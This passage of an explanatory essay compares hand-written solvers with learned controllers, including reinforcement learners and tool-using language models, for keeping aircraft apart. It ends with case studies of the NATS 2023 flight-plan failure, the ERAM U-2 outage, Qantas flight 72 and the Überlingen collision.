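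Falcon scored perfectly on coordination, the skill of meeting the agreed exit level and position of each flight. Its designers had written those agreements into the problem as a constraint. But nobody had fully translated the instructors' idea of safety into the model, and Falcon failed on safety.

### Agent Mallard

Agent Mallard, the newest Bluebird program, is designed to build that idea into its search. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rules-based planner for airspace in which aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes with a parallel lane on each side. The two outer lanes are 7 miles apart and aircraft stay within a mile of their lane, so two aircraft in different outer lanes are always at least 5 miles apart. The planner therefore chooses among a few lanes, levels and speeds instead of every possible heading.

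Mallard first gives each flight the most efficient plan, as if no other aircraft existed. It then simulates the next hour for the whole sector several times, with different winds and slower pilot responses. It also simulates 15 minutes in which the radio fails and every aircraft continues on its last instruction. A plan passes only if all aircraft stay separated in all of these runs.

When a simulation shows a conflict, Mallard takes the earliest one and classifies it by whether the aircraft are climbing, descending or level, the angle at which they meet, and their relative speed. Each class has a ranked list of remedies. For a head-on conflict at the same level, the first remedy is to move both aircraft into side lanes. For a crossing like the worked example, it would probably be for one aircraft to descend. Mallard inserts the remedy into the existing plans and simulates the whole sector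 again.

If the remedy causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to repair that one too, up to three repairs deep. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next remedy on the list. The 1989 program lacked this deeper search. Mallard is also not allowed to reverse a change, such as a move to the right, until the conflict that prompted it is over, which stops the search from looping.

Mallard stops searching at the first plan that is safe for everyone, even if a more efficient one exists. If it finds no safe plan, it sends the two aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. Its designers count this as a failure.

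Instructions depend on events instead of clock times. A plan might tell an aircraft to rejoin its route once it is more than 5 miles to the side of the other aircraft, so the instruction still makes sense if the wind delays them both. A controller can also trace every instruction to a particular conflict and remedy, which makes the plan easier to check than a bare list of headings.

Mallard has had very little testing so far. Controllers and instructors walked through example scenarios with the designers and found that its logic broadly matched their own reasoning. In early simulator tests on a few basic exercises, it resolved isolated conflicts without causing new ones. It has not yet taken the full set of trainee exercises that Hawk and Falcon took. Kent and colleagues have also not yet tested its displays with working controllers or collected figures on its computing time. Computing time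 matters because six remedies at each of three levels make up to 216 combinations, and each one needs a fresh simulation of the sector.

Hand-written planners like these can also produce different plans from the same input unless their designers fix the random seeds. Spencer's program chose at random between plans with equal scores. Falcon's optimiser generates its variations at random, and Mallard's simulations use random samples of wind and pilot behaviour.

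### What the model gets wrong or leaves out

The 23-second delay in the worked example leaves no margin. If the second aircraft flies 10 knots faster over the ground than predicted, perhaps because the wind forecast was wrong, the closest approach is 4.4 miles instead of 5. AutoResolver adds a buffer, normally 2 miles, when it checks a manoeuvre. That would raise the delay to 44 seconds, and with the same error the aircraft would be 6.3 miles apart at their closest.

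Prediction errors also grow with time. An error of 10 knots amounts to 1.3 miles after 8 minutes and 3.3 miles after 20. AutoResolver therefore normally waits until a conflict between en-route aircraft is 8 minutes away, because many of the conflicts predicted earlier would turn out to be false alarms. Climbs and descents are harder to predict than the steady cruise in the worked example, because pilots choose the rate. Only about a third of the conflicts in Erzberger's simulations were between two aircraft in steady cruise.

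Designers can put the uncertainty into the model. *Aircraft Conflict Resolution with Trajectory Recovery Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) cites an optimiser that allows for uncertain wind when it adjusts speeds, and Mallard samples different winds. But passing every sampled case doesn't prove safety in the cases between them, and the samples are only as realistic as the weather and aircraft models that produce them.

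Sometimes turns and speed changes alone cannot separate all the aircraft. Dias and colleagues spread 150 aircraft over three flight levels in 100 random patterns, and in 35 patterns at least one aircraft had to change level. When they halved the permitted turn to 15 degrees, this rose to 67 patterns. In such cases an exact solver can prove that its model has no solution, whereas Mallard can only report that it found none among its own remedies.

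As a last resort, AutoResolver passes the conflict to TSAFE, a separate program for conflicts less than about two minutes away. If TSAFE does not resolve it, the design relies on the aircraft's onboard collision avoidance equipment.

Omissions are hardest to fix when nobody has thought of them. Spencer estimated that hundreds of considerations could affect whether a solution was acceptable, but his program checked only a few. Kent and colleagues say that optimisers often produce routes that satisfy every constraint but look erratic to controllers, who expect standard flows and tidy headings and find it hard to express these preferences as a quantity to minimise.

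Erzberger ran into the same problem when he raised the simulated traffic beyond anything controllers had experienced. This produced conflicts that did not fit the kinds controllers usually solve, so he had to write new rules for them.

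## How does a learned controller keep aircraft apart, and how well does it do?

In the worked example, a learned controller goes straight from the two crossing aircraft's positions and speeds to an instruction such as "slow down", whereas a solver searches through manoeuvres. The quality of that instruction depends on how engineers trained the controller. They have tried copying human controllers, trial and error in a simulator, and connecting a general language model to the controls. Only the first method depends wholly on recorded human decisions, so step 3 of the argument is too broad in treating learned controllers as products of historical data.

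### Copying human controllers

Guleria, Tran and colleagues point out in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* that radar recordings of past traffic don't contain the conflicts a learned controller would need as examples, because human controllers resolved them before they developed. The recordings also make it hard to tell how any individual controller works. The researchers therefore staged conflicts in a simulation of one sector of Singapore's airspace and asked two controllers to resolve them. One resolved 612 and the other 571. Both could only turn aircraft, and neither had to deal with any new conflict that a turn caused.

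For each conflict, the program receives facts such as the angle between the tracks, each aircraft's distance from the crossing point and the number of other aircraft nearby. It then makes five predictions in a row:

1. which aircraft the controller will turn
2. how early the turn will begin
3. what heading the aircraft will take
4. how far it will go off its track
5. where it will rejoin its route

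Each prediction comes from a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The training procedure fits each tree to a different sample of the examples, and the forest combines the trees' answers. Each prediction becomes an input to the next, so an early mistake affects all later predictions.

The program picked the same aircraft as the first controller in 95.1 percent of conflicts and the same as the second in 93.7 percent. The first controller turned the aircraft that was further from the crossing point in 432 of the 612 conflicts, so always choosing the further aircraft would have matched that controller 71 percent of the time. The second controller more often turned the nearer aircraft, and always choosing that one would have matched 57 percent of the time. The program therefore learned more than which aircraft each controller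 usually turned. Its average error was 4 or 5 degrees in the heading and 1.2 to 1.6 miles in how far the aircraft left its track. These scores come from conflicts held back from training, but at the same five crossing points as the training conflicts.

### Why a match is not a safe separation

These scores measure agreement with a controller, but an instruction can differ from the controller's and still be safe. When the program chose to turn a different aircraft than the controller did, the two aircraft were usually about equally far from the crossing point, and turning either one might have worked. The second controller acted about two minutes earlier than the first and sent aircraft about 16 miles off track, compared with 11 for the first, yet both kept aircraft almost equally far apart, at 8.8 and 8.5 miles on average. A program that copied one controller perfectly would therefore score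 badly against the other while being just as safe.

A program that closely matches a controller's decisions can also be unsafe. In the worked example, the second aircraft has to lose 23 seconds to pass exactly 5 miles from the first. Suppose a controller orders that delay, and a program trained to copy the controller is off by 10 seconds. Predictions of 33 seconds and 13 seconds add equally to the average error, but the first leaves the aircraft 5.9 miles apart and the second leaves them 4.1 miles apart, which is a loss of separation. The two Singapore controllers left a buffer of more than 3 miles, which would absorb most errors of this size. But the average doesn't show how large the worst errors are, and the program isn't trained to treat 5 miles as a limit.

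Copying controllers is still useful because they ignore advice that looks strange to them. The European project MAHALO studied this problem and, according to CORDIS, found that controllers were more open to a system whose solutions matched their own preferences, but were reluctant to act on its advice without inspecting it first. These findings are about acceptance and don't show how often aircraft would lose separation. The project's coordinator, Stefano Bonelli, said that current AI models "simply lack the accuracy" to meet aviation's safety standards.

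JARVIS, another European project, has since tested such advice with eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, the controllers used a conflict detection tool, first by itself and then with added advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions.

### Trial and error in a simulator

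Reinforcement learning requires a simulator, a list of permitted actions and a reward. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) describes a system for air taxis, small aircraft that can hover. Every aircraft follows a fixed route and runs its own copy of the same neural network.

Once a second, the network receives an input called the state, which includes the aircraft's own speed and the difference between that and its preferred speed. For every other aircraft, the state includes the distance, the direction, and how fast the two are closing or passing sideways. The network then chooses whether to slow the aircraft by 5 knots, speed it up by 5 knots, or hold its present speed, but it cannot order a turn or a climb.

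After each action, the simulator gives the aircraft a reward, which depends on the situation:

- If the simulator predicts no conflict, the reward is positive, and it is larger the closer the aircraft is to its desired speed.
- If it predicts a conflict, there is a penalty that grows as the loss of separation gets nearer in time.
- If two aircraft are already within 5 miles, there is a further penalty that grows as the gap shrinks.
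- If they come within 500 feet, the penalty is 100 points, and the simulator removes both.

At first the network's weights are random, so its actions are little better than guesses. The training algorithm records the result of each action and compares the rewards with those the network predicted for that situation. It adjusts the weights to make actions that did better than predicted more likely. It also discourages any single update from changing an action's probability by more than about 20 percent, so that a few lucky runs don't overturn what the network has learned. Aziz and Wei ran eight simulations in parallel and updated the network 200 times, using about 75 days of simulated traffic.

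The network learns to maximise the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward t seconds from now, and γ is 0.99. Each second of delay therefore reduces a reward's weight by 1 percent. A near-collision five minutes away counts for 0.99³⁰⁰ of its full penalty, or about 5 points instead of 100.

The solver of Dias and colleagues treats separation as a constraint and rejects any plan that breaks it, whereas reinforcement learning only penalises a loss of separation and weighs that penalty against the reward for flying at the right speed. If the designers set the penalty and reward badly, the network may learn to balance separation and speed poorly. This may have happened when Aziz and Wei trained networks of three sizes. The largest kept aircraft closest to their desired speeds but had the most near-collisions, 37 per 1,000 runs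 against 1 or 2 for the others. They suggest that it may have over-optimised the speed reward or that a larger network needed more training.

The network was trained without recorded traffic, but it depends on the simulator, in which every aircraft knows the others' exact positions and every message arrives. A reinforcement learner picks up assumptions like these by training in a simulator where they always hold, whereas a solver's designers write them into its model.

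### How often simulated aircraft lost separation

Brittain and Wei's *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019) helped establish this line of research. It used BlueSky, an open-source traffic simulator, and had the aircraft choose a new speed every 12 seconds. Their follow-up, *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020), simulated 30 Airbus A320s per run on fixed, crossing routes in each of three sectors. The required separation was 3 miles.

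After 100,000 practice runs, the network was tested on 200 new runs in each sector. In two sectors, all 30 aircraft got through every run without losing separation. In the third, the average was 29.99 aircraft, which fits a single pair losing separation in one of the 200 runs. With speeds chosen at random, only 10 to 18 of the 30 got through on average. Earlier learned controllers averaged between 28.5 and just under 30. The study did not test a solver.

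Those test runs used the same sectors as the training runs. Aziz and Wei also tested their networks on three new layouts, with up to 20 aircraft per run in two of them and up to 10 in the third. The smallest network, which they judged the best, had at most 3 near-collisions per 1,000 runs on any of these layouts. Losses of separation were much more common. Summed over all pairs, aircraft spent an average of 30 seconds per run too close together where three routes merged, 97 seconds where the merged route then met a crossing, and 1,569 seconds (26 minutes) on the third layout, where the simulator drew the routes at random.

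In airline traffic, 26 minutes of lost separation would be a disaster for any control system. Some of it is due to the difficulty of the task the researchers set. The network could only change speeds, and they acknowledge that some of the random layouts had no solution unless every aircraft hovered. Five miles is also a wide separation zone for aircraft flying at 60 to 120 knots. On the random layout, the baseline, an older type of learned network, had 12 near-collisions per 1,000 runs but spent slightly less time in lost separation, 1,486 seconds.

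*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) extends the method to mixed fleets of drones. Its reward has five parts, and the penalty for losing separation is the main one.

### Learned controllers against a formula

Only a test of both systems on the same traffic can show whether a learned controller does better than a solver. Comparing Brittain and Wei's results with AutoResolver's would be misleading, because the two systems had different separation minimums, permitted manoeuvres and traffic.

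Researchers at Delft University of Technology have directly compared learned controllers with a method called Modified Voltage Potential (MVP). MVP predicts the closest approach of two aircraft and calculates a small change in velocity that would move them far enough apart at that moment, as if they were electric charges repelling each other. It counts as a solver here because it works from an explicit model and needs no training. It is much simpler than the solvers in the last section, since it applies a formula and does not search for the best plan for the whole group.

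In *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra expected learning to suit dense drone traffic. Formulas like MVP work well at moderate densities, but neighbours' reactions become hard to predict in dense traffic. The researchers trained one controller to change heading and speed, and another to change altitude as well. Overall, MVP still prevented more losses of separation. Unlike MVP, the learned method moved away early from neighbours that were not yet in conflict and dealt with head-on conflicts while the other aircraft was still far away.

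By contrast, a later comparison, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), found that learned controllers consistently lost separation less often than MVP when random errors were added to the positions that drones observed. One controller had trained with the errors and one without, and the two were about equally safe, so practice with faulty positions does not seem to explain the advantage.

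These two results are evidence against a simple version of steps 3 and 4, in which the written method always copes better. They don't settle which kind of program is safer, even for drones. Neither study compared a learned controller with a solver that plans for many aircraft together, and neither used airline traffic.

### Language models that call tools

A language model works with text, so it needs other programs to get traffic data and send commands to aircraft. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning*, Andriuškevičius and Sun (2024) gave a model written instructions and a set of these programs, called tools, which it runs by writing their names and inputs. One tool lists every aircraft's position, speed and altitude. Another calculates how soon and how closely each conflicting pair will pass. Others send a command to the simulator, monitor the traffic for a set time, or search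 a library of notes on earlier conflicts. The model reads each tool's output, chooses the next tool, and finishes when no conflict remains.

In one example with three aircraft, the model looked up the conflicts and turned one aircraft to a heading of 225 degrees. It checked again, found another conflict and had a second aircraft descend by 2,000 feet. Ordinary code handled the geometric calculations, and the model chose the manoeuvres. A language model learns about aviation mostly from general text, including published rules and guidelines, so this method doesn't depend on recordings of past traffic either.

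Andriuškevičius and Sun tested the system on 120 conflicts of two, three or four aircraft, each designed to end in a collision if nobody acted. They had no solver as a baseline, and compared models and set-ups with one another:

| Model and set-up | Resolved | Lost separation | Collision or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 112 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, one agent with notes | 119 | 1 | 0 |
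| GPT-4o, three agents | 116 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B, one agent | 62 | 45 | 13 |
| Llama 3 70B, one agent with notes | 91 | 23 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B, three agents | 115 | 3 | 2 |

In the set-ups with three agents, one made the plan, the second turned it into commands and the third checked the result.

The score of 119 probably overstates the system's ability. The library held notes on 110 conflicts "out of a possible 120", which suggests that the researchers built it from the same conflicts they used in the test. They also rewrote the instructions after studying the failures, then reran only the failed cases. The single GPT-4o agent resolved all of its failed cases. The three Llama agents failed again in four of their five cases, and all four ended in collisions. Because the researchers didn't rerun the earlier successes, we can't tell whether the new instructions would have made any of them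 fail.

A solver's written checks would rule out some of these failures. A Llama agent planned a vertical gap of 500 feet, and its output described this as more than the required 2,000. In other cases, the plan was for aircraft to stay at their altitude, and the agent responsible for commands sent none. Llama can also be too slow. On the university's own computers, it would have needed more than ten minutes for a conflict between four aircraft, while the pair in the worked example lose separation after five. A commercial service ran the same model far faster.

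Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, but this task may not need a larger one. In *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, Xue, Verma and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to further train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model had to steer one aircraft to a waypoint past five others by choosing among five turns. A separate written rule detected conflicts and called the model only when there was one.

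The trained GPT-2 reached the waypoint without a collision in 94.8 percent of 1,000 test runs. An ordinary neural network with about 12,000 adjustable weights made fewer unnecessary turns and succeeded in 96.1 percent, which still means 39 failures per 1,000 runs. Both had scored about 65 percent before training, so roughly two-thirds of the runs required no learned skill. Xue and colleagues intend their model for simulation and training, not as a replacement for certified controllers.

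*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) trains a language model for small drones on decisions that a program made in a simulator by following written rules. This is a form of imitation learning in which the model copies a program instead of a person, so it doesn't need historical traffic data either.

The most recent test is less encouraging. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine models' responses in realistic radio exchanges with a human controller's. Its main measure, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The best set-up scored 0.31. That score alone proves little, because a model could give a different instruction that was equally safe. The Singapore study has the same problem.

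Showing the models a sample transcript made eight of the nine sound more like the controller but did not improve their scores from an automated judge. All the models did better when they continued from the real conversation instead of from their own earlier replies, so their mistakes had been accumulating. The researchers conclude that the models often sound like controllers without making correct decisions, and recommend keeping them out of the control loop for now. They think the models could help draft routine messages or screen recorded ones.

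### The controllers' exam

Most of these experiments test whether a controller keeps aircraft from coming too close. Project Bluebird uses a stricter test, the exam for trainee controllers. Hawk and Falcon failed it on safety even though they kept aircraft separated. Neither is a learned controller, but a learned controller would have to meet the same standard.

The exam is open to any kind of program. Candidates can practise on about 30 exercises, and then control traffic in three others that their designers have not seen. A certified assessor makes the final decision from the instructors' written reports. Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors mark consistently by having at least seven of them assess each of 19 runs by human trainees and programs. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, which is well above chance, though below the 1 that would mean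 perfect agreement. The instructors were as consistent about the programs as about the people.

Carvell and colleagues blame the slow progress of automation partly on researchers who simplify the task to suit their technology. The experiments above give this some support. Brittain and Wei's aircraft could not turn or climb, and the Singapore controllers could only turn aircraft. The exam requires a program to combine headings, levels and agreements with neighbouring sectors.

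To train a reinforcement learner for this exam, engineers would have to turn the instructors' idea of safety into a reward. Carvell and colleagues plan to write such rewards and refine them with the instructors' help. With Hawk, the engineers could work directly from the written comments. When the assessor said Hawk's plans seemed short-term, they changed its rules so it identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner, and its planning passed the next time. With a learned controller, they would have to change the reward or the examples, retrain the network, and find out what else had changed in its behaviour. Kent and colleagues chose written rules for Agent Mallard because they wanted a planner that people could follow and verify.

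Bluebird has not ruled out learning. Aerospace America reports that NATS gave the project ten million historical flight records to develop its programs and calibrate its simulator. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes using that simulator to train and evaluate AI controllers, but does not cover their use in live operations. A controller that learned there by trial and error would not need to copy human decisions, but it would still depend indirectly on historical data, because past flights helped determine how the simulated aircraft behave.

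## What have deterministic systems done in situations nobody foresaw?

Step 4 of the argument is that solvers cope with situations nobody anticipated. Only systems in service can provide evidence on this, and four well-documented aviation failures provide some. The programs involved mostly follow written rules, so they are solvers only in the broad sense.

If a program failed because it broke its specification, the document that defines what it must do, then somebody made a coding error that a careful check of the code against the document could have found. The same check would have found nothing wrong if the program followed its specification into a case that the writers had missed.

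### One flight plan stops British airspace

Airlines flying through Europe file their flight plans with Eurocontrol, which adds extra waypoints (named positions along the route) and passes each plan to the countries concerned. At NATS, a program called FPRSA-R then picks out the British part of the route for the controllers' displays. On 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) sets out what happened next:

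1. The program found the waypoint where the aircraft would enter British airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point and found a candidate, SITET. Eurocontrol had added SITET, and the airline's original plan didn't contain it, so the program rejected it.
3. It rejected the next waypoint, ETRAT, for the same reason.
4. The next was Deauville in Normandy, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, so the program accepted it. But the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake, North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.
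5. The program now had a flight that left British airspace long before entering it. It treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, so that no corrupt data could reach a controller.

The backup then took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too. All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply and its own room, because its main purpose was to take over if hardware failed.

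Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the program handled 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. NATS also had four hours of stored plans, which became less accurate as flights changed their times and routes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Main system and backup stop |
| 08:59 | On-site engineers try restarting the software |
| 10:12 | They agree that the on-call specialist must come in |
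| 11:00 | Traffic limited to 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | Specialist arrives; full restarts of the hardware also fail |
| 12:30 | Limit cut to 60 flights an hour |
| 12:39 | NATS calls the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | Manufacturer tells the operator how to isolate the faulty message |
| 13:00 | Limit cut to 30 flights an hour |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | Last restrictions end |

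The restarts didn't help because the message switch that feeds plans to FPRSA-R kept any unprocessed plan at the front of its queue and sent it again as soon as the connection came back. Both programs were working as designed, and together they repeated the failure for four hours.

The Civil Aviation Authority estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, including 300,000 whose flights were cancelled, 95,000 who were delayed by over three hours, and 300,000 who had shorter delays. The review panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS checked its radar data and safety reports for the day and found no safety events resulting from the failure.

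The failure was largely a breach of the program's specification. NATS's design document covered waypoints with the same name, and Frequentis Comsoft acknowledged that its programmers had missed this logic because the coding was more complex than they expected. NATS adds that not every step in the document had been turned into a formal requirement. The situation was therefore not strictly novel, and the industry knows that more than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another.

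The combination was very rare, though. NATS lists six conditions a plan had to meet, and the program had processed over 15 million plans without failing in this way. If such a plan turns up about once in 15 million, a test on 100,000 randomly chosen plans would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including one. But a tester working from the design document could have written one on purpose, and the panel thought testing should have caught the missing code.

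The program did follow its design in shutting down completely. NATS told the panel that stopping was the safest option because the software couldn't distinguish one faulty plan from many. The panel was not persuaded, and thought the designers should have made the program set a troublesome plan aside and carry on.

In June 2024, NATS ran the same plan through the original 2018 software. That version also lacked the logic for duplicate names, but a separate check detected that the result was nonsensical and sent the plan to a person. NATS hadn't known that the check existed, and the manufacturer had left it out when it rewrote the software in 2021. This is some evidence for step 4, since a written program can handle a case its programmers never thought of if it tests whether its own answer makes sense.

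### A spy plane over Los Angeles

The Los Angeles en route centre handles high-altitude traffic over southern California and parts of three neighbouring states. On 30 April 2014 its main computer system, ERAM, failed because of the flight plan of a U-2, an Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that flies at about 60,000 feet.

The U-2 was flying under visual flight rules, which are more common at low altitude. ERAM therefore began to process a route for it at 10,000 feet, according to the FAA statement in CBS News' *FAA says U-2 spy plane data snarled L.A. air traffic*. In ERAM's calculations, this put the U-2 among many other aircraft, and working out the routes needed to keep them all apart used so much memory that ERAM's other flight processing stopped.

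People familiar with the incident gave Reuters a more detailed account (Carrier Management, 2014). They said the plan contained no altitude. A controller typed in the usual 60,000 feet, but the system began evaluating every altitude from the ground up. The plan was already unusually long because the aircraft would enter and leave the centre's airspace several times. ERAM limits how much data it accepts for each aircraft, and this plan exceeded the limit, so ERAM restarted repeatedly.

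Controllers could still see aircraft on a backup system, and they passed flight details to neighbouring centres by telephone and on paper slips. The FAA ordered aircraft bound for the region to stay on the ground. ERAM was running again after 46 minutes, and there were no accidents or injuries. Los Angeles International Airport alone had 27 cancellations, 212 delays and 27 diversions, according to Los Angeles Times figures quoted by WFYI (2014).

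Public accounts don't show whether ERAM broke its specification. If its designers set the data limit deliberately, the program followed its specification, but they failed to give it a harmless way to refuse a flight plan that was too big. The FAA's remedy suggests this, since it made an altitude compulsory in every flight plan and added memory. Jeff Moss, a security expert interviewed by Reuters, thought ordinary testing should have exposed the problem, because testers are supposed to type absurd values into every field. The aircraft itself was also foreseeable, since U-2s often fly in the area.

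Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a failure of the solver itself. The model had the wrong altitude for the aircraft, which made a routine calculation too large for the computer. Dias and colleagues' solver could also run out of time, but that affected only its own plan, whereas ERAM's calculation caused other functions to fail too.

### Qantas flight 72

Both of those systems could stop without putting an aircraft in immediate danger, but the flight computers of an Airbus A330 can't, because they move the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down. To prevent a stall, the computers push the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, becomes too large.

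On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send spikes, which are brief and wildly wrong values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) explains how the aircraft's computers were supposed to filter them. They compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of these differed sharply from the other readings, the computers kept using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings as valid.

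This worked for a single spike, and for a unit whose readings drifted or jumped to a wrong value and stayed there. It failed if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. On flight 72, a false reading of 50.6 degrees got through at that moment. The computers averaged it with the healthy unit's reading, got 26 degrees, and commanded the nose down.

The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

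In this case the program did what its specification required. For most other measurements, the A330's computers used the middle of the three values, so a single wildly wrong value would not be used. The designers chose an average for the angle of attack because of where the sensors sit on the fuselage, and added the 1.2-second rule as protection. Airbus had considered spikes when it assessed the design in the early 1990s, and concluded that the rule could withstand any failure of a single unit. Its engineers knew that spikes occurred, but in their experience a flight had very few, if any.

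The same unit had malfunctioned on the same aircraft in September 2006. Stall warnings came and went for half an hour, with no reported effect on the flight path. The accident therefore required both a faulty unit and an unlucky interval between spikes. Investigators know of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Airbus redesigned the rule after the accident.

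### Two aircraft descending together

When two airliners with TCAS II come too close, their units coordinate by radio to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. The aircraft may still collide if a pilot does the opposite, so version 7 of the software could reverse both instructions during an encounter. It could not do so while the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. If one crew descended as instructed and the other descended instead of climbing, the aircraft could go down together within that distance, on a collision course, and neither crew would receive a new instruction.

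An encounter of this kind took place over Japan on 31 January 2001. A trainee controller confused two Japan Airlines flight numbers and told the wrong aircraft, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the 747's crew and an instruction to descend to the crew of the other aircraft, a DC-10. The 747's captain kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended. The pilots swerved at the last moment, and the aircraft missed each other by little more than 100 metres. About 100 of the 677 people on board were injured.

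Seventeen months later, on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. As both aircraft descended, TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend faster and the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, but it never reversed its instructions. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instruction, and all 71 people on board died.

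The German investigators named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending as the immediate causes. They also found that the international rules and the manuals contradicted each other in places about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. The TCAS software had followed its specification, but the specification's rules for reversing an instruction did not deal properly with a pilot who disobeys. Engineers had proposed a change to those rules before the collision. Eurocontrol found that the change would have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had followed the reversed instruction and the Tupolev had kept descending.

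The corrected software, version 7.1, checks whether each aircraft is following its TCAS instruction. If one isn't, the software can reverse the instruction to the crew that is complying. The standard for version 7.1 appeared in 2008, and European rules gave airlines until December 2015 to install it on existing aircraft.

### The argument from flawed requirements

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who has studied software in accidents for decades, has an explanation for why so many failures look like this. Software carries out its instructions and doesn't wear out as a metal part does, so when it contributes to an accident, the fault lies in the design. Engineers have fairly good methods for finding code that departs from its requirements, but they tend to miss flaws in the requirements themselves, such as a wrong assumption about how the rest of the system behaves or an equipment state that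 nobody provided for. Leveson concludes that software can be perfectly reliable, in the sense of always meeting its requirements, and still be unsafe.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau considers it widely accepted that aerospace software problems usually come from incomplete requirements, particularly about how systems interact and which conditions the software must handle. It cites Leveson and the software engineer Robyn Lutz for this finding.

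Qantas 72 and TCAS II fit the argument well, and Los Angeles probably does. The British failure fits only in part. It was triggered by a programmer's omission, a kind of cause Leveson says is unusual. But the omission led to a national shutdown because of the design around the program. The backup was identical, there was no way to set a flight plan aside, and the message switch kept sending the same one.

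The argument is a serious problem for step 4 and for Parnas's version of the case. The proof of correctness Parnas asks for can only show whether a program meets its specification. It might have exposed the missing logic at NATS if someone had written that part of the design document as a formal requirement. The Airbus filter and the TCAS reversal rules would have passed unless their requirements had already covered the case that went wrong.

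Designers can leave something out of a reward function or training data just as they can leave it out of a specification, so none of this favors learned controllers.

### How far the reply holds

Defenders of deterministic software can fairly point out that when it fails, engineers can reproduce the failure, explain it and permanently remove the cause. Several of these systems also failed safely, causing delays but no deaths.

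The British case supports most of this. Frequentis Comsoft estimates that it found a solution within half an hour of being called. NATS corrected the program three weeks after the failure, and ten months on NATS could still run the same flight plan through an older version and learn something new. A frozen network also repeats its mistakes, so failures can be reproduced in either kind of system. The advantage of hand-written software, as with Hawk's written rules, is that its failures are easier to explain and fix. Investigators could identify the missing logic in FPRSA-R and the 1.2-second rule in the Airbus computers, and engineers could then change only the part at fault.

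Explanations can still be incomplete. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau worked out exactly how the flight computers let the false data through, but never established why the air data unit produced it. The cause was probably in the hardware, and the redesigned filter protects against the spikes whatever causes them.

Whether a repair fixes a system for good is more doubtful, because it removes one cause of failure and others may remain. ERAM had another serious failure in August 2015, when a software tool on the controllers' workstations overloaded its memory and disrupted thousands of flights over several days. Later changes can also remove repairs and safeguards. The 2018 version of FPRSA-R had a useful check that was lost when the manufacturer rewrote the software. A known flaw can also stay in service for years. The deadline for airlines in Europe to install the corrected TCAS was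 more than 13 years after the Überlingen collision.

The claim about safe failure depends on whether the system is allowed to stop. FPRSA-R and ERAM prepare information for controllers, who had backups and could keep aircraft on the ground. Even then, safety depended on people acting in time. NATS limited traffic because controllers might otherwise have had to handle aircraft without flight data. An aircraft in cruise cannot wait on the ground, and when two aircraft are seconds from collision, there is even less time for a system to pause. The claim is therefore strong for traffic flow management and flight plan processing, weaker for separating aircraft already in the air, and weakest for collision avoidance, where a gap in the rules can kill people before anyone discovers it.

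These four cases can't show how often hand-written software fails in unforeseen situations. They are well known because something went wrong and people investigated. The Australian investigators found no sign that software-based flight controls had, in general, fallen short of the required level of safety, and Airbus told them that its newer, more complex aircraft had a lower accident rate than earlier generations.

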